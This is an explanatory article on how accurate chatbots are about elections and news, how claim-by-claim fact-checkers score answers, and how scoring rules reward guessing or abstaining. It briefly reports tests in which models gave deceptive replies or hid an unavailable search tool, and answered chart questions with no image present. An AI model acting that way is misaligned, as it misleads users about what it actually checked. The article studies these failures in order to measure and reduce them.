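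McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (NPR, 2026) reports on the Dewey Square Group's test of seven chatbots, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the test's results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. States United's *AI and Elections* describes two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI.

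| Test | Was search on? | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Available to every model | Outdated or inaccurate reply | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Available to every model | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete reply | 29% |
| Dewey Square, in Bot Mutiny | In Google's search products and Perplexity; otherwise unclear | Outdated or inaccurate reply about voting logistics | 13.9% |
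| Schaul and Duncan | Chatbots cited websites, but perhaps not in every guide | Wrong district, among guides that named one | 22% |
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | Unclear | At least one factual error in an election answer | Nearly 36% |
| States United, second round | Unclear | Verifiable factual error | 0% |

The results range from 0% to 36%, partly because the tests counted different things. The two tests that counted outdated or inaccurate replies about voting procedures found similar rates, 12% and 13.9%. States United found no factual errors in its second round, down from 6.9% for Google's AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT in the first, but many of the replies were incomplete and did not direct voters to official sources.

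De la Fuente and colleagues report that 12% of English replies could meaningfully mislead voters. But their coding rules define an "incomplete" reply as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. By that standard, the share of replies that could harm voters is closer to 29%. This figure may not apply nationwide, because they chose states with recent rule changes and disputes. They also ran each question only once.

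Some reports about the Post's study confused missing answers with wrong ones. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) appeared under a line that gave the error rate as nearly 48%, but that was the share of guides that named no congressional district. Of the 52% that did name one, 22% named the wrong one, so about 11% of all guides had the wrong district and 41% had the right one. A guide without a district is a poor guide, but it doesn't direct a voter to the wrong race. ChatGPT, AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong district least often because they usually named none, while Claude and Alexa+ were wrong for more than a fifth of addresses.

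Voters could infer little about a reply's accuracy from the number and type of its citations. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were the most accurate models in the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, with 89% and 84% of their English replies accurate and complete. GPT-5.5 cited about three sources per reply, 95% of them from governments, while Gemini cited about nine, 38% of them from governments.

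The wording was often no more reliable a sign of accuracy. de la Fuente and colleagues found that models frequently gave definite answers about rules that were conditional or had recently changed. In the Post's test, Claude introduced a list of candidates in Wyoming with "Here's what I can confirm" and then listed two candidates for state offices as running for the US Senate. Most guides included a warning that they might be wrong, but it often came below a long answer and applied to everything in it.

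### When a correction is already online

If an error persists because no good source exists, publishing one should help. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this in an analysis published in August 2026. Its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models a neutral question about a claim before and after publishing a fact-check of it. Full Fact does not say whether search was on, though some answers cited web pages.

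In five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before it published the relevant fact-check and 6 after. Many of the questions concerned images. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro described a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real, and all three corrected this after the fact-check appeared. But two Gemini models continued to treat an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, as genuine, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

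A correction can also introduce a new error. Grok had attributed a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected the quotation but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

These results show that publishing a correction doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will use it. They don't show which step failed, because the chatbot might not have searched, might not have found the article, or might have found it but not used it. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors.

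OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used developer interfaces instead of the products most people use. OpenAI added that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, which is a fair objection to two of the three. It also reported that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it, so the test cannot show what users would have seen when the claims first spread.

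### Evidence that chatbots inform people

All these studies grade answers, but the best evidence here on what people learn is more favourable to chatbots. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in the UK how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

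On the topics they had researched, people in both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less. In the researchers' statistical model, doing research had an effect of 0.26. Using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users also finished about two minutes sooner. A separate trial with 1,711 people found no difference when GPT-4o was told to persuade or flatter the user.

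The interval is consistent with chatbots being anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. Luettgau and colleagues report that it also extends beyond the range of differences they had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The trial therefore found no difference between chatbots and search, but it did not establish that they are equally good.

The study by Luettgau and colleagues also provides little evidence about retrieval. They note that they did not study the newest chatbots, which can typically search the internet. The chatbots they tested apparently answered from their parameters, on subjects that many texts discuss.

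This may explain why the results look so different from those of the election tests. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked loaded questions based on misleading claims about elections, and the models rejected the claim in 91% of English replies. The models did best on old fraud claims that fact-checkers had already covered. A chatbot may well leave someone better informed about climate policy and still give them the wrong deadline for fixing a ballot. In its summary of the trial, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute still advises people to check other sources where possible.

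### Does a system with search need to know when it is unsure?

Yona and colleagues argue that a model with search still needs to gauge its own uncertainty, because it must decide when to search and which source to trust. One reply is that a system could always search, as one of OpenAI's interfaces does.

Whether that is a good policy depends on how reliable the search is. Let *p* be the chance that the model is right without searching, *s* the chance that it is right after searching, and *c* the cost of a search, measured on the same scale. Searching is worthwhile if

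*s* − *c* > *p*

Suppose a model is confident on 70 of 100 questions and gets 66 of them right, and is unsure on the other 30 and gets 6 right. If its answers after a search are right 90% of the time, searching only when unsure gives 66 + 27 = 93 right answers with 30 searches, while searching every time gives 90 with 100 searches. But if that accuracy is 97%, searching every time gives 97 right answers, compared with about 95 for searching only when unsure.

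The strongest argument for always searching is that it can catch confident errors. A model that searches only when unsure will not look up the station if it names KIRO-TV in 95 of 100 runs. It also will not check Arizona's limit if texts written before the law changed have made it confident in the old one. For subjects like elections, searching every time is probably safer than relying on the model's confidence, and the poor results for replies without citations are consistent with this.

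But a system that always searches still has to decide how far to trust what it finds. Suppose only KVOS-TV and KIRO-TV are possible, the model gives KVOS-TV a probability *p*, and it finds a page that names KIRO-TV. If such pages are right with probability *r*, the probability of KVOS-TV becomes

P(KVOS-TV | page) = *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]

With *r* = 0.8, a model that started at 95% for KVOS-TV should still give it 83%, while one that started at 55% should drop to 23% and switch to KIRO-TV. A model that ignored its own confidence would follow the page in both cases. But a model that started at 95% for the wrong station would reject a correct page. Developers could reduce this risk by giving official or recent pages more weight, but an official page can be old and a recent one can be AI-generated.

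Sometimes a search finds nothing, and the model has to tell the user so. OpenAI tested this by asking questions that required browsing while the browsing tool returned only errors. GPT-5.2 Thinking gave a deceptive reply 9.1% of the time. In a later OpenAI test, with both models at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention that the search tool was unavailable ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

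A prompt's instructions can make such failures more likely. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, GPT-5.2 Thinking still tried to answer 54% of the time. The rate rose to 88.8% when the prompt required a strict format, such as a single integer, which leaves no room to mention that the image is missing.

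## Checking an answer claim by claim

A search may turn up a good source for one claim in an answer and nothing for the claim next to it. As Min, Krishna and colleagues found in *FActScore* (2023), the average sentence in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of the sentences mixed information that Wikipedia supported with information that it did not. One verdict per sentence would hide this, so fact-checking systems work through an answer in steps:

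1. A language model, the splitter, divides the answer into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. In an example from *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" becomes "Albert Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921".
3. It discards anything that nobody could check, such as opinions and advice.
4. A search tool looks for evidence about each remaining claim.
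5. Another model, the checker, compares the claim with the evidence and labels it supported, contradicted or undecided.
6. The system computes a score for the answer or has a model correct it.

### Precision, recall and F1@K

Suppose an answer makes *N* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them. Factual precision is the supported share:

precision = *S* / *N*

Precision favours answers that say very little. A biography consisting only of "Einstein was a physicist" would get a perfect score. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore also measures recall against a target of *K* supported claims, and combines the two:

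recall up to *K* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the evidence supports no claims, F1@*K* is 0. An answer with 8 claims, 6 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75. With *K* = 10, its recall is 0.6 and its F1@10 is about 0.67. The one-sentence biography has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1, so its F1@10 is 0.18.

The choice of *K* can affect the score as much as the answer does. With *K* = 6, the same eight claims would score 0.86. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets *K* to the median number of claims that the tested models make in a subject area. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses the VeriScore method with GPT-5, sets it to the median number of *supported* claims. Under either rule, *K* depends on which models are compared.

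An answer can also lose points for being brief. On one set of questions that didn't call for long answers, Song and colleagues found that evidence supported 74.7% of GPT-4o's claims and 72.7% of Claude 3 Haiku's. GPT-4o still scored lower, partly because it made 3.4 claims per answer, below the target of 4, while Haiku made 5.5.

### FActScore and SAFE

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Software split each biography into individual facts, human annotators corrected the split, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% of those from ChatGPT and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation did not indicate whether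 a sentence was supported.

These systems are long obsolete, but later work still builds on the FActScore definition, under which a fact counts as supported if a chosen source backs it, even if the source is wrong. The definition rests on three assumptions: nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, but an answer about the causes of a war probably would not.

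Because human checking cost about $4 per biography, Min and colleagues automated it. They report an error rate below 2%, but this measures the gap between the automatic and human scores for a whole set of biographies, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. By this measure, a checker that labelled InstructGPT's facts at random would be off by 7.5 points, because it would give a score of about 50% and the human score was 42.5%. One of their checkers, which read passages from Wikipedia, was off by 14.1 points. No single checker stayed below 2% for all three systems.

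SAFE extended the method beyond biographies. It searches Google instead of Wikipedia, rewrites vague claims, and removes those it labels irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues ran its splitting steps on five texts and found that SAFE removed 11% of the 211 claims, but more than half of those were relevant. SAFE also split a remark about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, starting with the claim that it "is a place". Trivial claims like this are almost always true, so they can inflate precision.

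Song and colleagues' method, VeriScore, extracts only checkable claims and keeps details such as dates and places attached to them. It counts a claim as supported only if the evidence supports every part and contradicts none. When people applied these rules to 320 claims from language models, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and 42.2% undecided.

VeriScore then merges "contradicted" and "undecided" into "unsupported", so at a precision of 55%, the other 45% of the claims are unsupported but not necessarily false. Song and colleagues looked further into 15 undecided claims. They confirmed one, found weak evidence against another, and found two others too vague to check. The other 11 remained undecided.

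The score also depends on how the splitter divides the text. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a text that says France is in Europe and puts its 2026 population, excluding the overseas departments, at 64.5 million. VeriScore splits this into two claims. TriQua counts four units, because it treats the year and the exclusion of overseas departments as separate parts of the second claim. If only the year were wrong, precision would be 50% with VeriScore and 75% with TriQua. Neither figure is more correct, but models can be compared fairly only if the same splitter processes all their answers. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) likewise concludes that any such score depends on the splitting method.

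### What happens when every claim says "may"

Suppose a model rewrites the answer with eight claims and adds "may" to each. "The series debuted on KIRO-TV" becomes "The series may have debuted on KIRO-TV". The model knows no more than before, but its score could stay the same, rise or fall to zero:

| What the system does with the hedged claims | Claims counted | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@10 |
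|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The splitter removes every "may" | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| The splitter keeps "may", and the checker accepts each claim as a possibility | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| The splitter discards the claims as speculation | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

Hedging only the two wrong claims would be useful. If the splitter discarded those two, the answer would have six supported claims out of six and an F1@10 of 0.75. But if a system kept the hedges and accepted them, the model would score 0.89, the same as the model that hedged everything.

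Published systems differ in how they treat hedges. TriQua instructs its splitter to keep words like "can" and "may" in claims but to leave out speculation, predictions and opinions. In the worked examples, "potentially carcinogenic" stays in a claim about a chemical, while a paragraph containing "I suspect" and "will likely destroy local businesses" yields no claims. Under these rules, "It may have debuted on KIRO-TV" would probably reach the checker with its hedge, but "I suspect it debuted on KIRO-TV" might be dropped.

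VeriScore's instructions exclude hypotheticals, such as statements with "would be". A splitter could reasonably read "may have debuted" as a hypothetical or as a claim about the past. In CREDENCE, automatic rules check whether each claim in the splitter's output makes only one assertion, whether names, dates and numbers have been kept, and whether any claims repeat each other. The output could lose every "may" and still pass all three tests, whatever the splitter was told about hedges.

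If the hedge does reach the checker, it is unclear what would count as evidence against the claim. Jiang and colleagues use the standard logical definition of possibility, in which ◇*c* means "possibly *c*" and □*c* means "necessarily *c*":

◇*c* = ¬□¬*c*

A claim is possible if it is true in at least one situation that the available information leaves open, so a checker's verdict depends on whose information it uses. If the model's information left KIRO-TV open, a checker using that information will accept KIRO-TV as possible, but one using a page that names KVOS-TV will reject it.

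Jiang and colleagues observe that claim-checking research offers limited guidance on hedging. Developers can test their own systems by scoring the same answers with and without "may". If adding "may" raises the score, the system is rewarding the wording.

### Weighting recall by importance

F1@*K* treats a person's profession and the name of their dog as equally important. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, replace the target *K* with a list of facts that a good answer should contain. They retrieve documents about the question, extract facts from them and merge duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, they calculate:

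importance = α × relevance + β × salience

weighted recall = total importance of the facts covered / total importance of all listed facts

The constants α and β set the balance between the two ratings. If three facts have importances of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1, an answer that covers only the first has an ordinary recall of 0.33 but a weighted recall of 0.63. Jafari and colleagues find that models generally cover the important facts better than the full list.

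This removes the dependence on what other models write, but the result now depends on the retrieved documents. Jafari and colleagues checked Llama 3.1 70B's biographies of people from the FActScore test against passages retrieved from Wikipedia and measured a precision of only 14.0%. The older ChatGPT had scored 58.3% when people did the checking. Llama is unlikely to be four times worse, and the passages yielded an average of only 11.4 reference facts per person, so many true claims were probably missing from them and counted as unsupported.

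### Training one model to do the checking

SAFE runs its steps separately for each claim, so it searches for the same person or event many times. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to manage the whole process. The model lists the claims, rates its confidence in each one as high, medium or low, and groups claims about the same subject. If its confidence is high for a whole group, it judges the group without searching. Otherwise it searches, writes a short memo on the results and uses the memo to judge all the claims in the group.

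Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the 1,447 worked examples used for training, with access to the correct labels. The trained model, based on Qwen3-8B, needed about 3 searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE and 16 for the earlier system that used the fewest.

Part of this saving comes from the model skipping searches when it is confident, which means it judges those claims without checking them against independent evidence. The checking model may well have learned the same error, from the same kind of texts, as the model that wrote the answer.

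Asking a model to repeat its answer doesn't show that the answer is true either. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, describe a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then invented biographical details to fit. Its repeated biographies were very similar, because each sentence had to fit the ones before it. When asked about the profession alone, the model gave inconsistent answers. Fan and colleagues therefore turn each claim into a separate question. This can expose a guess that is hard to detect in the full biography, but not an error that the model repeats every time.

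### Correcting the answer automatically

A system that finds unsupported claims can also try to fix them. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that each claim is true from all the retrieved passages that support or contradict it. The system labels a claim true if its probability is above 50%, false if it is below, and unverified if it is exactly 50%. It then gives the false and unverified claims, along with the evidence on the false ones, to a language model that rewrites the answer. If the new version has higher precision, the system keeps it and repeats the process until precision reaches a set threshold or stops improving.

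This raised average precision by 0.21 across four language models on a set of explanatory answers, half of which a model had deliberately made wrong. But the same kind of automatic checker both guided the corrections and scored the results. The rewriting step can also delete a claim just because the search found nothing about it, which raises precision even if the claim was true.

The results were less encouraging in a small human study of 30 answers. The system fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims, but it kept only 60.9% of the correct ones fully intact and lost 27.7%. The average answer had 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones, so the system fixed about 1.6 errors per answer and lost about 1.2 correct claims. That trade may be worthwhile for drug doses, but someone who wanted a full explanation might prefer the original answer with the doubtful claims marked.

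Correction helped little when answers were already good. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured gains close to zero on history answers, most of which had a precision above 89%, and several rival methods made those answers worse.

### How often the checkers are wrong

For someone relying on a checker, the most dangerous mistake is accepting an unsupported claim. Zheng and colleagues measured how often this happens on answers that people had already labelled:

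| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 42.1% |
| EAVer, based on Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 35.9% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older systems, because Zheng and colleagues matched claims by similar wording, and FActScore's splitter produced few claims that matched the reference list. Still, even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

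The more unsupported claims an answer contains, the less a reader can rely on the checker's approval of any one claim. Suppose a checker accepts every supported claim and 36% of the unsupported ones. If 2 of an answer's 8 claims are unsupported, the checker will accept 6.7 claims on average, and about 11% of those will be unsupported. If 4 of the 8 are unsupported, that share rises to about 26%.

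Scores for whole answers are more reliable than verdicts on single claims. TriQua's scores for 157 biographies correlated with human scores at about 0.9 and differed from them by about 8 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to tell a poor biography from a good one, but not to rank two that are nearly equal.

Splitting a claim into parts can introduce errors. If a checker judges each part correctly 95% of the time, a fully supported claim with four parts will pass only about 81% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. This may help explain why checking short claims whole worked better in Liu, Thoma and Rettinger's tests. With one model, Qwen3.5-122B, checking whole claims achieved an F1 score of 87.6%, against 83.5% for TriQua. The advantage was much smaller with a larger model, and splitting may still help when the system has to find the evidence itself.

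### Evidence in the wrong place

A checker can miss evidence it has been given. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave five open models claims along with the evidence needed to judge them. They placed the evidence at eleven positions in unrelated text that ranged from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer, and was lower when the evidence was in the middle than when it was at the beginning or end.

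Qwen2.5-7B judged 62% of the claims in one dataset correctly with no evidence and 82% with only the relevant evidence. When that evidence was in the middle of the longest text, accuracy dropped to 52%, which is worse than with no evidence and barely better than guessing. The larger and newer Qwen3-32B scored at least 76% with the evidence in the same position, whatever the length of the text. Position may matter even less for current frontier models, but a short memo like EAVer's is a sensible precaution.

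Besides long texts, the models had trouble with claims that require combining facts from several pages. Even when given only the correct evidence, all five were right just 61% to 65% of the time.

### When people disagree or the reference is wrong

These error rates are measured against human labels, but people also make mistakes and disagree. When two annotators labelled the same facts for Min and colleagues, they agreed on 96% of those from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues also re-examined 30 facts from PerplexityAI that annotators had marked as unsupported. In three cases the annotator had made a mistake, and in another Wikipedia was wrong and contradicted itself. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger examined 50 of TriQua's apparent errors and found that the two main causes were flawed or ambiguous reference labels and TriQua being too strict.

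Annotators can disagree about a claim without anyone making a mistake. In the study by Song and colleagues, three annotators judged the same 50 claims from the same search results and agreed unanimously on 82% of them. Some disagreements came from a misread name or a long, complicated claim. But annotators also differed over whether evidence that something "could" happen supports a claim that it "can", and over how much a reader may infer from an indirect source.

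Song and colleagues give an example of an ambiguous claim, "As a battery discharges, the chemical reactions inside the battery slow down." A source says that reactions drive the current when a battery is discharged. If "discharges" means "starts to supply power," the source suggests that the reactions speed up. If it means "continues to run down," the source doesn't address the claim. A checker that has to choose one label will hide this ambiguity, so it would be better to record the disagreement or rewrite the claim before checking it.

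### What "verified" means

Calling a claim verified means that specific evidence supported it, as judged by a specific method on a specific date. A useful record includes the claim, the evidence, the method and the date. For the television series, it might read: "The series debuted on KVOS-TV; supported by Apple TV's listing for Norway; one human reader; 1 December 2026."

If any of the four changes, the verdict may change too. The claim would fail if the British Columbia privacy commissioner's report were the only evidence. Another reader might reject the Apple TV listing because its text also appears elsewhere on the web. Before the law changed, an official page could have verified Arizona's old deadline of five business days, but not for the 2026 election. If the claim that "the series *may* have debuted on KIRO-TV" passed a check, that result does not cover the same claim without "may".

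## How scoring rules reward guessing, abstaining or hedging

An evaluator marks each reply as right, wrong or missing, and a scoring rule combines the marks into one number. Developers use these scores to compare and select models, so the rule influences what later models do when they are unsure. A model that doesn't know where *To Serve and Protect* debuted can name a station with or without a hedge, or say "I don't know", and the rule determines which response scores highest.

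### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. If its best guess has a chance *p* of being right, the expected scores are

guess: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

abstain: 0

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that if a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, abstaining is never a model's best choice, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Even a guess with a 2% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

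The system cards that laboratories publish about new models often contain enough detail to show differences that are missing from accuracy scores. In figures from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI divides replies to SimpleQA into right, wrong and abstained. The small reasoning version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. Its accuracy was two percentage points higher, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

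Readers who have the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can apply their own scoring rule. Subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones gives −4 for the GPT-5 model and −51 for o4-mini. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses this subtraction and calls the result "net score". OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying how much better each is than the next.

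Most tests that developers compete on score answers by plain accuracy or something close to it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential ones in 2025 and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer that is partly made up.

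### Where the guesses come from

Scoring may explain why guessing persists, but Kalai and colleagues trace its origin to pretraining. They compare writing a true statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the easier task if an evaluator accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above a certain cutoff. For a model without prompts, they prove that

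error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration at the cutoff. The evaluator measures misclassification on a half-and-half mix of valid statements and random errors. Pretraining tends to make δ small, and a birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the ratio is small too. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore also write false ones, even if every training text is true.

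A second theorem estimates how many errors to expect. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have memorised those facts, but their share indicates how many others it never saw. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, relies on the fact that training can't depend on an answer missing from the data, so that answer could just as well be drawn at random after training. Neither theorem rules out that later training could teach the model to abstain, though this would make it less calibrated in this technical sense.

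### A penalty for each level of confidence

To make abstaining worthwhile, an evaluator can subtract *L* points for a wrong answer and give 0 for an abstention. The expected score of an answer is then

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

which is positive only when *p* > *L* / (1 + *L*). An evaluator who wants the model to answer only above some confidence *t* sets the two equal and solves for the penalty:

*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

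| Answer only above | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The expected scores assume that the model's confidence is correct. An overconfident model will answer too often under any of these penalties.

An evaluator can create the same incentives without negative marks by giving 1 for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. If "I don't know" scores 0.75, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues chose this version for their main experiment because it is easier to understand.

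No single confidence threshold suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. Under a net score, which subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, a model scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold would be dangerously low for the lift and perhaps too high for a quiz.

Wei and colleagues summarised SimpleQA results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over the attempted ones. It looks like a compromise between knowledge and caution. With *c* right answers, *i* wrong ones and *n* abstentions,

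F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

A guess raises a model's expected F-score whenever its probability of being right, *p*, is more than half the model's current F-score, because replacing one abstention with a guess adds *p* to the expected number of right answers and 1 to the denominator. This threshold is lower than the one Wei and colleagues give when they warn that a guess always raises the expected score if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model with an F-score of 40% gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right, and the threshold is lower still for models with lower scores.

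### Telling the model how it will be scored

If the evaluator applies a penalty only after the model answers, the prompt doesn't indicate whether the model should guess freely, as in a quiz, or answer cautiously, as in a hospital. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, which state in the question how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are scored. With a *closed rubric*, the prompt contains the question but not the scoring.

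They tested the effect on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran these models in February 2026, and newer ones such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 series have since appeared. The purpose was to see which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
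2. The same model sees both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

With a closed rubric, the check removed many wrong answers but also some right ones. Kalai and colleagues report accuracy and net score, which differ by the share of wrong answers. The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Model | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check |
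|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check loses 10 right answers and prevents 19 wrong ones per 100 questions, so it raises the score once the penalty for a wrong answer reaches a little over half a point. A smaller penalty is enough for the other three models.

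Kalai and colleagues then added the rubric to each question, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The check now came out ahead for every model at every penalty:

| Model | Score at penalty 0 | With check | Score at penalty 1 | With check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

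At penalty 0, where abstaining is pointless, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The gains over a single answer are therefore unsurprising, and they take three calls to the model instead of one. At penalty 1, the original check also won with the closed rubric. The open rubric's contribution is to let one system guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when they do, so a developer no longer has to give up accuracy to reduce errors.

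Without the check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at penalty 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the models were instructed to answer only when more than 75% confident. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

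Errors in SimpleQA's answer key affect an estimated 3% of the questions and explain only a small part of this. If a perfect model were marked wrong on all of those questions, it would still score 0.97 − 9 × 0.03 = 0.70 at penalty 9. But high penalties magnify such errors, so they require a cleaner answer key than accuracy does.

Stating the rubric also changes the comparison between o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which Kalai and colleagues tested separately:

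| Model | What the prompt contained | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question and zero-penalty rubric | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Question and zero-penalty rubric | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini looked less knowledgeable partly because it declined to guess. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy likewise rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess. Accuracy with a closed rubric therefore depends on both what a model knows and how willing it is to answer.

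The research group Epoch AI uses a zero-penalty instruction for this reason when it runs the 1,000-question test by Haas and colleagues. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Since August 2026, the prompt has included the sentence "This is a guessing game, not a test." Among the models Epoch AI retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. This makes accuracy a fairer measure of knowledge, but the results no longer show how a model behaves when a wrong answer would do harm.

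The main argument against open rubrics is that they are unrealistic. People seldom tell a chatbot that a wrong answer loses three points, and a model might learn to abstain only when told the penalty. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use. A closed test could also measure whether a model recognises by itself that a question about a drug dose calls for more caution than one about a television station. But evaluators would have to agree on how heavily to penalise each error. It seems sensible to use open rubrics to test whether a model can adjust its caution to a stated penalty, and closed ones to test whether it adjusts without being told.

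### AA-Omniscience and two kinds of reliability

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a prominent current test, penalizes wrong answers but doesn't tell models how large the penalty is. It asks models without search or other tools 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, including law, health and software. It tells them in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so a model can't tell whether to answer at 55% confidence or only at 90%.

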